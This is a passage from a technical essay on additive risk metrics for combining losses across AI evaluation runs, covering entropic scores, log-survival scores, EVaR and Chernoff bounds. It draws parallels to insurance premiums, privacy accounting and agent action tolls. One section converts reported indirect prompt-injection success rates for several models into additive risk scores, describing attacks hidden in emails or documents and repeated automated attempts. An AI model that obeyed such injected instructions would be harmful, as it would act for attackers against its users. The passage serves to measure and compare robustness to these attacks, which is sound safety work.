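Take t = 2. The weight on values of a above 1 and up to 2 must equal the weight on values above 2 and up to 4, which must equal the weight on values above 4 and up to 8, and so on. Infinitely many equal weights can add up to at most 1 only if all of them are 0. The same argument works for intervals closer to 0 and for negative values. The only places left for any weight are −∞, 0 and ∞, so the metric must be

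M(X) = α · min X + β · E[X] + γ · max X,

with non-negative α, β and γ that add up to 1.

To weight large losses more heavily than the expectation does, such a metric must put some weight γ on the largest possible loss, however unlikely that loss is. If γ = 1%, a largest possible loss of 100 adds 1 to the score, whether its probability is one in a thousand or one in a trillion. Most evaluators are probably better off choosing a scale, because K_a with a finite a at least depends on how likely the catastrophe is.

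Laudagé and Liebrich (2026), in *Meyer Risk Measures*, find a similar conflict from another starting point. They study metrics that rank one loss as worse than another whenever everyone with at least a certain level of risk aversion does. K_0.05 is an example. Everyone at least as risk-averse as K_0.05 finds the catastrophe run worse than a certain loss of 2, and K_0.05 ranks it as worse too. They show that this consistency is typically incompatible with scores that scale in proportion to the losses, except for the metric that uses the worst possible outcome.

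### The assumed cap

The largest possible loss is often the number that an evaluator knows least about, and K_a can depend heavily on it. The next table holds the expected loss at 0.1 and makes the catastrophe larger and correspondingly rarer:

| Catastrophic loss | Probability | Expectation | K_0.001 | K_0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.105 | 2.75 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.172 | 816 |
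| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 199 | 9,770 |

When a catastrophe with loss L and probability p dominates the average of exp(aX), K_a is close to L − log(1/p)/a. At a = 0.05, making the catastrophe ten times rarer then lowers the score by only 46, while making it ten times larger raises the score by 9L. The same thing happens with a smaller a, but only at larger losses, as the column for K_0.001 shows.

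A very unlikely loss can determine most of the score. If we add a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 1,000 to the original catastrophe run, its expected loss rises by only 0.000001, but K_0.05 rises from 2.75 to about 586. We could not tell the two versions apart with any realistic number of test runs. An evaluator who reports K_0.05 should therefore also report the assumed cap, and preferably the score under a higher cap.

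### When there is no cap

Some useful models of harm have no largest loss. If incidents arrive at random and independently of one another, their number in a month follows a Poisson distribution, which allows any number of them. The entropic metrics still work here. With one incident expected per month and a loss of 100 for each,

K_a = (exp(100a) − 1) / a,

which is 2,948 at a = 0.05, close to the 2,750 for 1,000 catastrophe runs.

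A second theorem by Mu and colleagues covers all losses for which E[exp(aX)] is finite for every a. The monotone additive metrics are again weighted averages of K_a, but all the weight must lie between two finite values of a. The largest possible loss can't have any weight, because any positive weight on it would give an infinite score to a non-negative loss with no upper limit. Mu and colleagues also rule out weights that extend to arbitrarily large a. They construct a loss that takes each value n with a probability small enough to keep E[exp(aX)] finite for every a, but large enough to make the weighted average infinite.

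Normally distributed losses belong to this class, and for them the formula becomes very simple. A normal loss with expectation m and variance s² has

K_a = m + (a/2) · s²,

so every metric in the theorem scores it as the expectation plus a multiple of the variance. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding that such a score isn't monotone, because two normal losses with different variances never dominate each other.

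The shortcut is safe only when the possible loss from a single run is small compared with 1/a, however many runs are added together. For a million catastrophe runs at a = 0.05, the shortcut gives about 350,000, but the true score is 2.75 million. As runs are added, the distribution of their total gets closer to normal near its centre, but K_0.05 depends on outcomes far out in the tail, where the normal distribution fits poorly.

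Exponential losses show why these theorems are consistent with the uniqueness of the expectation, which Fritz and colleagues prove for wider classes. Suppose a metric gives every exponential loss a finite score and, on bounded losses, is a weighted average of K_a that puts total weight w on values of a at or above some positive b. Take an exponential loss X with scale 1/b, for which E[exp(bX)] is infinite, and cap it at n. By monotonicity, the uncapped loss must score at least as much as the capped one, which scores at least w times its K_b. As n grows, K_b of the capped loss grows without limit, so the uncapped loss can have a finite score only if w is 0.

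This works for every positive b, so no positive a can have any weight. If the class also contains exponentially distributed gains, the same argument with the signs reversed rules out negative a, and all the weight must be on a = 0, which gives the expectation.

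## What if runs are combined by their worst outcome or by the chance of any catastrophe?

All the results so far concern the sum of the losses, but some harms don't add up that way. If an agent has already leaked a customer database, leaking the same data again does little further harm, so the evaluator may care only whether a leak happens at all. A regulator may limit the worst single incident rather than the total. For both purposes, some scores are monotone and additive across independent runs, even when the losses have very heavy tails.

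### The log-survival score

The probability that 1,000 independent catastrophe runs all pass without a catastrophe is a product, 0.999^1000, or 36.8%. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. For losses that are never negative, and if any positive loss counts as a catastrophe, the log-survival score is

S(X) = −log P(X = 0).

One run with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe scores 0.0010005, and 1,000 such runs score 1.0005. The probability of no catastrophe across all 1,000 runs is exp(−1.0005), which is again 36.8%.

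The score is additive because a sum of non-negative losses is 0 only if each loss is 0. It is monotone because a dominating loss is at least as likely to exceed 0.

This makes a simple risk budget possible. If a developer accepts at most a 1% chance of any catastrophe, the budget is −log 0.99 = 0.01005, which is enough for ten runs that each have a 0.001 chance of catastrophe. A run with a 0.002 chance uses about as much of the budget as two of those runs.

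For rare catastrophes, the log-survival score is almost the same as the expected number of catastrophes, since −log(1 − p) is close to p when p is small. When catastrophes are likely, the two measures can rank options differently. Ten runs that each have an even chance of a catastrophe produce five on average and have a log-survival score of 6.93. A single run that is certain to end in one catastrophe has an infinite score. The ten runs are therefore safer by the log-survival score, because they have a 1 in 1,024 chance of avoiding catastrophe, but the single run is safer by the expected number. I would use the log-survival score only where a second catastrophe adds little to the harm of the first.

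### Why it ignores the size of a catastrophe

The log-survival score is a limit of entropic metrics with negative a. If we write a = −b and multiply the metric by b, we get

b · K_−b(X) = −log E[exp(−bX)].

As b grows, exp(−bX) stays at 1 when X is 0 and shrinks towards 0 when X is positive. Its expectation therefore approaches P(X = 0), and the whole expression approaches S(X). The factor b is needed because K_−b alone approaches the smallest possible loss, which is 0 for the catastrophe run.

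Each b · K_−b is monotone and additive, so the limit is too. But the limit also discounts large losses as much as possible, so losses of one cent, 100 and a million all count the same. The mishap run, which loses 1 with probability 0.1, has a log-survival score of 0.105, about 105 times that of the catastrophe run, although both have the same expected loss.

The theorems on monotone additive metrics don't cover this score because they require finite scores, and this one is infinite for any guaranteed positive loss. It also violates the continuity condition of the combined-choices theorem, since adding a guaranteed one-cent cost to a catastrophe run raises its score from 0.001 to infinity.

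An evaluator can avoid that by counting only losses above some threshold, such as 50, as catastrophes. But then the score is no longer additive when the runs' losses are summed. In a thousand mishap runs, no loss exceeds 50, but the total is about 100. To keep the score additive, the threshold has to apply to each run separately, which means combining the runs by their worst loss.

### Scores for the worst run

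The worst of several losses is at most t exactly when each of them is at most t. For independent losses X and Y,

P(max(X, Y) ≤ t) = P(X ≤ t) · P(Y ≤ t),

so the threshold score −log P(X ≤ t) adds over independent maxima. This works for any threshold and any loss distribution. At t = 0 it is the log-survival score.

| Threshold t | Mishap run | Catastrophe run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.105 | 0.0010005 |
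| 1 to 100 | 0 | 0.0010005 |
| 100 and above | 0 | 0 |

Each row includes its lower end but not its upper end. One loss dominates another exactly when its threshold score is at least as high at every t, so the scores across all t contain all the information in the cumulative curve.

An evaluator who wants a single number can pick several thresholds, give each a fixed weight and add up the weighted scores. The total is still monotone, and it is still additive when independent runs are combined by their worst outcome. With a weight of 1 at t = 0 and a weight of 1,000 at t = 50, the mishap run scores 0.105 and the catastrophe run scores 1.0015. So when runs are combined this way, a score can be monotone, additive and tail-sensitive without any cap on losses.

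A score that is additive when runs are combined by their worst outcome can't measure harm in its original units. If two runs each have a certain loss of c, the worst outcome is also c, so the score M must satisfy M(c) = 2M(c). M(c) must therefore be 0 or infinity, so a certain loss of 5 can't have a score of 5.

These scores also cannot replace a metric of the total loss. When losses are non-negative, the total is at least as large as the worst loss, so the sum of the threshold scores can understate the risk that the total exceeds t but cannot overstate it. For example, no single catastrophe run can lose more than 100, so at a threshold of 100 the scores of 1,000 such runs sum to 0, even though their total loss exceeds 100 in 26% of cases.

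### When one huge loss makes the total large

Sums and maxima nearly coincide when tails are heavy enough. The total then exceeds a very high threshold almost only because one of the losses does. Fritz and colleagues use this to construct a monotone additive statistic for losses with an infinite expectation. Their tail coefficient compares the tail with 1/n:

ψ(X) = lim n · P(X > n), as n grows.

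Tasche's loss exceeds x with probability 1/(2 + x). Its tail coefficient is 1, because n · P(X > n) = n/(2 + n) approaches 1 as n grows. For the sum of two independent such losses, n · P(X + Y > n) is 2.006 at n = 1,000 and 2.001 at n = 10,000, so the coefficient of the sum is 2.

Monotonicity holds because a dominating loss is at least as likely as the loss it dominates to exceed any given n. For additivity, Fritz and colleagues derive upper and lower bounds on the probability that X + Y exceeds n. They fix m large enough that X and Y both almost always lie between −m and m.

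- **From below:** the total exceeds n whenever one loss exceeds n + m and the other lies between −m and m. For large n, this gives almost P(X > n) + P(Y > n).
- **From above:** if one loss is at most m, the other must exceed n − m. If both are above m, at least one must also exceed n/2. The second case requires two unusual losses at once, so its probability is only a small fraction of 1/n.

After multiplying by n, both bounds approach ψ(X) + ψ(Y) as m grows. The coefficient is also additive over maxima, because the chance that the worst loss exceeds n is close to P(X > n) + P(Y > n) for large n.

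Every loss with a finite expectation has a coefficient of 0. For a non-negative loss, the probabilities P(X > 1), P(X > 2) and so on add up to at most E[X]. Since these probabilities never increase and their sum is finite, they fall faster than 1/n, so n · P(X > n) goes to 0. The catastrophe run, the mishap run and a guaranteed loss of a million therefore all score 0.

Fritz and colleagues allow the factor n to be replaced by any non-decreasing sequence, such as n², whose neighbouring terms have a ratio approaching 1 and which grows by at most a constant factor when n doubles. A loss that exceeds x with probability 1/x² for x above 1 has an expectation of 2, and its coefficient is 1 when the factor is n².

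We can then add this coefficient to the expectation, for losses with a finite expectation for which n² · P(X > n) has a finite limit. On this class, the sum is monotone and additive, and it gives a guaranteed loss of c the value c. It scores the example 3, while the expectation alone gives 2. This doesn't contradict the uniqueness of the expectation, because the class leaves out some losses with finite expectations, such as those that exceed x with probability x^(−1.5).

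But the coefficient isn't much use for safety. If we cap the loss in the example at a trillion, its score drops from 3 to just under 2, because a capped loss has no tail beyond its cap. The catastrophe run still scores 0.1. The coefficient measures only the far end of an unlimited tail, and no finite number of runs can show what that end looks like.

### Turning k-attempt figures into scores that add

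The log-survival score is much closer to what AI developers already report. When they test agents, they often report the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in k attempts. A common example is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in an email or document the agent will process. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied these attacks in a large public competition, and the security company Gray Swan has built a benchmark from attacks submitted to its competitions.

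Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on 37 of the benchmark's scenarios. Each reported chance q of at least one success converts to a score of −log(1 − q). These scores add across independent series of attempts, and a total score s corresponds to a chance of 1 − exp(−s) that at least one attack succeeds. The last column applies this to 100 independent targets, each attacked 15 times, assuming the scenarios are as varied as those in the benchmark.

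| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | Score for 15 attempts | Any success on 100 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.0101 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 0.0492 | 99.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 0.0672 | 99.9% |

The last column hardly separates Opus 5 from Fable 5, because both are almost certain to fail somewhere. By score, though, Fable 5 carries about 37% more risk per target than Opus 5, and Opus 5 uses up a risk budget about five times as fast as Fable 5.1. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust of the other developers' models, with a success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts and a score of 0.0965.

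Calculating the success rate over several attempts from the rate for one assumes that attempts on the same target are independent. Anthropic counted five successful attacks in 7,124 test runs of Fable 5.1, or 0.07%. Independent attempts at that rate would produce at least one success 0.70% of the time after 10 attempts and 1.05% after 15. The assumption fits Fable 5.1, though five successes are thin evidence. It fits Fable 5 less well, since independent attempts at 0.6% would give 8.6% after 15 attempts, noticeably more than the reported 6.5%.

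The difference is much larger in longer series. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that, without safeguards, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. The score for one attempt is 0.196, so 200 independent attempts would score 39.2, and at least one would almost certainly succeed. The reported 78.6% corresponds to a score of 1.54, equivalent to about eight independent attempts. Repeated attempts are not independent when they share a cause, such as a scenario that is easy to attack.

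A second test in the Fable 5.1 card shows the same pattern for coding agents. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, after training on those scenarios against earlier Claude models. Anthropic calls this setup deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the target in advance and risk detection if they keep trying. These are the results with the models' extended reasoning switched on and without the additional probes that look for injected instructions:

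| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Score if attempts were independent | Score from scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 19.4 | 1.49 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 5.4 | 1.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.60 | 0.19 |

The last column is the negative log of the share of scenarios that withstood all 200 attempts, which for Fable 5.1 is −log(9/40) = 1.49. If only the first breach of a system matters, this is the score to add up over independently chosen systems, and by it Fable 5.1 looks about a third worse than Opus 5. If every successful attack does separate damage, the expected number of successes is a better measure. Fable 5.1 has 18.5 per scenario and Opus 5 has 5.4, a ratio of about three and a half.

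Some benchmarks report the chance that all k attempts go well. This is a survival probability, so the score is its negative logarithm. A test that records no failures scores 0, but this may only mean that the test was too short. Forecasting rarer failures requires other methods.

### Testing the same prompt many times

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) sends the same prompt to a model repeatedly to estimate the chance of failure per response. Broadwater adapted the method from reliability engineering, where engineers stress electronic parts to make them fail sooner. The study tested four models on about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories, such as fraud and privacy violations. A conventional test drew three responses per prompt at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. A deeper test drew 100 per prompt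 at that temperature and fewer at higher ones. Another language model judged whether each response was safe and coherent.

In the conventional test, two small models looked almost equally safe. Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. In the deeper test, 19.5% of Gemma's responses failed, compared with 7.8% for GPT-OSS. Broadwater multiplies these rates by the number of queries to get about 19,500 and 7,800 expected failures per 100,000 queries.

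Those expected counts add up, but they don't give the chance of no failures in a series. The log-survival score per response is 0.217 for Gemma and 0.081 for GPT-OSS. For ten independent responses to randomly chosen prompts, the scores sum to 2.17 and 0.81, so the chance of no failure is 11% for Gemma and 44% for GPT-OSS. Broadwater presents independence as a practical approximation, since responses can be correlated, for example through a shared server state.

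Broadwater says the gap between the two tests arises because shallow testing hides failures. I doubt that this fully explains it, because drawing more responses makes an average more precise but doesn't shift it in one direction. Applying the conventional test's scoring rule to the failure types in the deeper test gives expected scores of about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. With three responses to each of 90 prompts, chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference from the observed scores of 0.978 and 0.989, so something else must have differed between the tests.

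The depth of testing does matter for another of Broadwater's measures, the share of prompts with no observed failure. As expected, that share was lower in the deeper test for all four models. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 97% chance of producing no failures in three responses, but only a 37% chance in 100 responses. The shares from two tests are comparable only if both tests use the same number of responses per prompt.

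Broadwater also varies the definition of failure, from harmful responses only to a broad definition that includes missing refusals and gibberish. If gibberish is the mildest failure and a harmful response the most severe, these definitions work like three thresholds for the worst response, and each gives a score that adds over independent responses:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
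|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 0.055 | 0.013 |
| Harmful responses and missing refusals | 0.217 | 0.017 |
| All of these and gibberish | 0.217 | 0.081 |

Gemma has the higher score in every row, so its severity distribution dominates that of GPT-OSS, and every monotone metric ranks Gemma as at least as risky. The gap ranges from a factor of about 2.7 to a factor of 12.5, depending on the definition. The order also depends on treating gibberish as mild. If gibberish counted as worse than a missing refusal, GPT-OSS would have more failures above that threshold (7.4% against 5.4%), and neither model would dominate the other.

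Most safety benchmarks don't record enough to make this comparison. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 rely mainly or only on how often a yes-or-no outcome occurs. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use.

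## How can scores that add up give a bound on the tail of the total loss?

An evaluator can score every run with the entropic metric K_a at several values of a, add the scores for each a separately, and only then convert the sums into a bound on the tail of the total loss. For the 1,000 catastrophe runs, which each lose 100 with probability 0.001, this method shows that the total has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding 662. The expected total is 100, and the true 99.9th percentile is 500.

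### From sums to a limit

Let L be the total loss, t a threshold and a any positive number. The quantity exp(a(L − t)) is at least 1 whenever L reaches t, and it is never negative. Its expectation is therefore at least as large as the probability that L reaches t:

P(L ≥ t) ≤ E[exp(a(L − t))] = exp(a(K_a(L) − t)).

This is the Chernoff bound. To find a limit that the total exceeds with probability at most δ, we set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for t:

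t = K_a(L) + log(1/δ)/a.

For independent runs, K_a(L) is simply the sum of the runs' scores. The limit is valid for every positive a, so the evaluator can use whichever a makes it lowest. For the 1,000 catastrophe runs and δ = 0.001:

| a | Sum of K_a | log(1/δ)/a | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 105 | 6,908 | 7,013 |
| 0.005 | 130 | 1,382 | 1,511 |
| 0.01 | 172 | 691 | 863 |
| 0.02 | 318 | 345 | 664 |
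| 0.03 | 630 | 230 | 860 |
| 0.05 | 2,750 | 138 | 2,888 |

A small a keeps the sum close to the expected total but makes the conversion add more to the bound, while a large a does the opposite. The best value is about 0.019, which gives a bound of 662. Choosing a from a coarse list loosens the bound very little, since a = 0.02 gives 664.

The limit is conservative, because a total above 662 requires at least seven catastrophes, and the probability of that is about one in 12,000 rather than one in 1,000. The evaluator can also choose a threshold first and then bound the probability of reaching it. For a total of at least 1,000, the tightest bound is about one in 1.3 million, and the true probability is about one in 9 million.

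Including more runs only requires adding their scores to each column. Another 1,000 mishap runs, which each lose 1 with probability 0.1, add 100.9 to the sum at a = 0.02 and raise the limit there from 664 to 765. The scores of the first 1,000 runs don't change.

Recording the score at several values of a also largely answers the objection about pooling. A million catastrophe runs score 2.75 million at a = 0.05 but only about 105,200 at a = 0.001. Converting the second score to a limit adds 6,900, giving about 112,000, close to the true 99.9th percentile of about 110,000. So the evaluator doesn't need to know the number of runs in advance, as long as the list includes values of a small enough for a long series.

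### Entropic value at risk

The limit with the best a is itself a risk measure. *Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2012) introduced it under that name (EVaR for short) as the tightest upper limit on VaR and CVaR that the Chernoff bound can give. At the 99.9% level, the total loss of the 1,000 catastrophe runs has a VaR of 500, a CVaR of about 568 and an EVaR of 662.

Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler (2017), in *An Analytical Study of Norms and Banach Spaces*, describe EVaR as coherent, so it is monotone and subadditive, and it doubles when every loss doubles. A single K_a lacks this last property, but EVaR has it because the best a halves when the losses double. An evaluator who uses EVaR therefore chooses a probability δ instead of a scale for large losses, and δ is much easier to explain to a regulator.

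EVaR is also fairly insensitive to the choice of δ. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler show that for non-negative losses, replacing δ with a smaller value δ′ raises EVaR by a factor of at most log(δ′)/log(δ). Lowering δ from one in 1,000 to one in a million can therefore at most double EVaR, and in the running example it raises EVaR from 662 to 989.

But EVaR isn't additive, even though it is built from scores that are. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler show that it equals the largest possible loss whenever that loss has a probability of at least δ. In a single catastrophe run, the largest loss is 100 and has a probability of 0.001, so the run's EVaR at δ = 0.001 is 100. The EVaRs of 1,000 such runs add up to 100,000, while the EVaR of their total loss is 662. These figures differ because the best a for one run differs from the best a for the series.

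*Properties of the entropic risk measure EVaR in relation to selected distributions* (2024) derives explicit EVaR formulas for several distributions, including the Poisson, so these don't require a search for the best a. If the number of catastrophes is Poisson with mean 1, EVaR is 663, almost the same as for the 1,000 runs.

### Premiums and capital in insurance

Insurers have used K_a for decades under the name "exponential premium". Suppose an insurer with utility function u charges the premium P that leaves its expected utility unchanged when it takes on a loss S, so that E[u(P − S)] = u(0). If u is exponential, with u(x) = −exp(−ax), the condition becomes

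exp(aP) = E[exp(aS)], and therefore P = K_a(S).

*On Additive Premium Calculation Principles* proves that such a premium is additive only if the utility function is linear or exponential. If it is linear, the premium equals the expected loss.

The theorem does not specify which a the insurer should use. *Premium Calculations from Top Down* chooses it by starting from the whole portfolio. The insurer first decides how much capital R it holds and what probability ε of ruin it accepts, then charges each policy its expected loss plus log(1/ε)/(2R) times its variance. Because this rule is additive, the premiums for the individual policies add up to what the portfolio needs.

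The variance rule is the small-risk approximation of K_a with a = log(1/ε)/R. With this a, the conversion term log(1/ε)/a in the Chernoff bound equals the capital R. So if the insurer charges K_a itself, the total loss exceeds the premiums plus the capital with probability at most ε.

An AI developer could choose *a* in the same way. With a reserve of 364 and an accepted probability of 0.001 that the money runs out, *a* is about 0.019. Each catastrophe run is then charged 0.298, about three times its expected loss, so 1,000 runs bring in 298. Adding the reserve gives 662, the same limit as before.

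*Premium Calculations from Top Down* also considers an insurer that has to pay dividends on its capital and therefore looks for the best amount to hold. This leads to a premium based on the standard deviation, which isn't additive. Similarly, the scores behind EVaR add up while a is fixed, but optimising a for each total breaks additivity. Teams that make separate decisions should therefore agree on one a beforehand, and optimise it only when they report a bound for the whole series.

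### Privacy accounting

The closest precedent in machine learning comes from differential privacy, a standard for training on personal data without revealing whether any one person's record was included. A training procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if adding or removing one record raises the probability of any set of outcomes by at most a factor of exp(ε), plus δ. Developers achieve this by adding random noise at each training step. Each step still reveals a little information, so they have to track the total.

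The loss here is the privacy loss, the logarithm of how much more likely an outcome is with the record than without it. It is random because the noise is random, and the losses from successive steps add up.

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, built a "moments accountant" that works in three stages:

1. For each step and each of several orders λ, it calculates log E[exp(λc)], where c is the privacy loss. This is λ times K_λ of the privacy loss.
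2. It adds these numbers over all steps, separately for each λ.
3. At the end, it subtracts λε from each sum, takes the exponential, and uses the smallest result as δ.

The last stage is the Chernoff bound again. Orders up to 32 were enough for their purposes.

Abadi and colleagues give an example with 10,000 steps, each using about 1% of the data, a noise level of σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001. Their approximation for one step, which omits the smaller terms, is q²λ(λ + 1)/((1 − q)σ²), where q = 0.01 is the share of the data. Over 10,000 steps this adds up to about 0.063 · λ(λ + 1), and the conversion gives an ε of about 1.77 at the best λ. Their exact numerical calculation gives 1.26, while the best earlier method gives 9.34 for the same training run.

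The difference is larger than it looks, because ε is an exponent. Ignoring δ, an ε of 1.26 means that one record can make an outcome at most 3.5 times as likely, while an ε of 9.34 allows a factor of about 11,400. The earlier method bounds the tail for each step and then combines those bounds. Abadi and colleagues note that combining tail bounds directly can give quite a loose result, which is the main reason to add the scores first and convert only the total to a tail bound.

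Training steps aren't fully independent, since each one starts from the model that the earlier steps produced. For each step, the accountant therefore uses the highest score that any earlier outcome could lead to. The sum of these scores is an upper limit on the score for the whole training run.

Researchers have since absorbed the moments accountant into a framework called Rényi differential privacy. Its central quantity, the Rényi divergence of order α, equals K_(α−1) of the privacy loss. *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?* (Bok, 2026) describes how Rényi accountants now compete with "lossless" accountants, which track the whole distribution of the privacy loss and so lose nothing in the final conversion. The libraries Opacus and JAX-Privacy contain both kinds.

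Lossless accounting has generally been considered tighter than Rényi accounting. But Bok finds that for training with fixed-size batches, a new Rényi bound often gives a lower ε when the number of steps is large. The lossless method was still better for short training runs in several of Bok's comparisons. Both methods replace the unknown data with a worst case, but a lossless accountant needs one worst case that covers every threshold at once, while a Rényi accountant can use a different one for each order.

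Similarly, a safety evaluator who knows the exact loss distribution of every catastrophe run can calculate the distribution of the total and report 500 instead of 662. Adding the K_a scores is more useful when different teams supply them, or when only an upper limit on each K_a is available.

### Tolls for an agent's actions

In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) proposes charging AI agents a toll for each action with outside effects, such as a payment or a database deletion. The toll is the risk of the final loss if the agent acts, minus the risk if it takes a safe default instead, such as saving an email as a draft. Chen measures both risks with K_a, given everything that has happened so far. The agent may act only if a cautious estimate of the toll fits within its remaining budget.

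Related actions share one account, so that an agent can't lower the toll by splitting an action into parts. In the companion paper, *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026), the toll on the total paid to a customer is 1.5 times the amount above $50. A $500 refund has a toll of 675. With ten $50 coupons, the toll is zero for the first and 75 for each of the other nine, for the same total of 675. The tolls always sum to the toll on the total payout, but the toll for each coupon depends on the coupons before it. This dependence makes sense for payments to the same customer, but not for independent runs.

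Chen tested the budgets in four settings and measured how much was needed before the system allowed half of the agent's actions, weighted by how consequential they were. It took 289 units for simulated refunds, 576 for recorded retail tasks, 1,014 for airline tasks and 6,457 for database work, where deleting a single table requires a reserve of about 6,400. (Another passage says that database budgets up to 8,000 never reached one half, but it also reports a maximum of 55%.)

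The guarantee in these tests comes from setting a reserve for each action, not from adding up K_a. Chen sets each reserve to cover the action's extra loss with high probability, and divides the accepted probability of failure equally among the actions. The probability that at least one reserve falls short is then at most the sum of the separate probabilities.

This approach requires very large reserves for rare catastrophes. With 1,000 catastrophe runs and a total failure probability of 0.001, each reserve could fail with a probability of only one in a million. Since each run has a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 100, every reserve would have to be 100, and the total would be 100,000 instead of 662. To get the guarantee, Chen accepts that the reserves will often exceed the actual losses. The approach has an advantage for heavy-tailed losses, because a high percentile is finite even when K_a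 is infinite for every positive a.

### Planning one step at a time

K_a also suits agents that make a series of choices, because the best choice under K_a is the same whether they plan ahead or decide on the spot. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of receiving a difficult request. If the request arrives, the agent can either take a 4% risk of losing 100 or accept a certain loss of 60. Otherwise, it loses nothing.

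| Option | CVaR at 95%, after the request | CVaR at 95%, beforehand | K_0.05, after the request | K_0.05, beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% risk of losing 100 | 80 | 40 | 38.6 | 27.5 |
| Certain loss of 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 47.1 |

Under CVaR, the agent would plan to take the risk but decide against it when the request arrived. Under K_0.05, it would take the risk both times. The two choices agree because E[exp(aX)] is an average of its values after each possible event, so an option that is better after the request and equal otherwise is also better beforehand. *RASR* (2022), a paper on risk-averse planning, lists the entropic metric as consistent over time and both CVaR and EVaR as inconsistent.

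Actuaries call a premium with this property iterative, because they can calculate it in stages. Goovaerts and De Vylder (1979), in *A Note on Iterative Premium Calculation Principles*, report that among premiums based on a utility function, only those with linear or exponential utility are iterative, and these are also the only additive ones. *Calculation of Stop-Loss Premiums* adds that, under a mild continuity condition, no other premium rule is both additive and iterative.

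Consistency lets a planner find the best actions with much less computation. The planner can start with the last step, find the best action in each situation, and work backwards. At every step, the score of an action is its immediate loss plus K_a of the scores that may follow. The loss so far doesn't affect the choice, because it adds the same amount to every option. With CVaR, the best action can depend on the loss so far, so the planner has to solve the problem separately for each possible value of that loss.

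Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, trace this use of the entropic metric to a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson. They call it the most widely used measure in risk-sensitive planning, mainly because it is mathematically manageable.

Practitioners still tend to prefer VaR, CVaR or the probability of crossing a threshold, because a is hard to interpret. In *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) find the best policy for every value of a, then use the Chernoff bound to pick the policy with the best guarantee for the measure the user cares about. They only need to compare finitely many policies, because the best policy stays the same over whole intervals of a. Typically, only one action in one situation changes between neighboring intervals. The policy with the best bound isn't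 always the best by CVaR or VaR itself.

### Infinite scores and changing plans

The method needs only one positive a for which every run has a finite K_a. Suppose the evaluator adds one run to the 1,000 catastrophe runs, and its loss is exponentially distributed with mean 20. Its K_a is infinite from a = 0.05 upwards, so the a = 0.05 column no longer gives a limit. At a = 0.02 the run scores 25.5, which raises the limit only from 664 to 689. However, a single run with a lognormal or power-law loss makes the total infinite at every positive a, so the method gives no limit.

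Capping the loss makes the scores finite again, but the limit may then depend on the cap. Giving each catastrophe run an extra one-in-a-billion chance of losing 1,000 multiplies K_0.05 by more than 200 but raises the limit for 1,000 runs only from 662 to about 770, because the evaluator can switch to a smaller a. If the rare loss is 10,000 instead, the limit rises to about 5,750. The true 99.9th percentile is 500 in all three cases, because the chance of even one such loss in 1,000 runs is about one in a million.

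Adding the scores also requires that the runs be independent, or at least that each run's K_a never exceed its recorded value, whatever happened in earlier runs. Under this weaker condition, an evaluator can choose later runs in response to earlier results. But the sums then depend on those results too, so the bound is no longer guaranteed to hold if the evaluator picks the best a afterwards. Abadi and colleagues avoid a similar problem by fixing the number of steps and the privacy settings in advance. Another solution is to divide δ among the values of a on the list. With the six values in the table above, log(1/δ) becomes log(6/δ), and the limit for 1,000 catastrophe runs at a = 0.02 rises from 664 to 753.

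## What happens when evaluation runs are not independent?

If runs can fail together, the scores of single runs may no longer add up to the score of the series. Expectations still add exactly, and the sum of the CVaRs is still an upper bound on the CVaR of the series, but the sum of the entropic scores can be far below the entropic score of the series. AI evaluators often face this problem because runs of one model share its weights and usually its prompts, tools and graders, so one flaw can affect every run.

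### One flaw, many failures

In the most extreme case, a single hidden cause decides the outcome of all 1,000 catastrophe runs. With probability 0.001 every run loses 100, and otherwise none does. Each run's loss has the same distribution as before, but the total is now either 100,000 or 0.

For a less extreme and more realistic case, suppose there is a 99% chance that the model is sound and never causes a catastrophe, and a 1% chance that it has a flaw that makes each run fail with probability 0.1. The runs would be independent if the evaluator knew whether the model was flawed. Because the evaluator doesn't know, the result of each run changes the probabilities for the others. The first run has a 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 chance of losing 100, as before. If it does lose 100, the model must be flawed, and the chance that the next run loses 100 rises to 0.1.

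| Metric | Sum of single scores | Total if independent | Total with possible flaw | Total if all fail together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CVaR at 95% | 2,000 | 347 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
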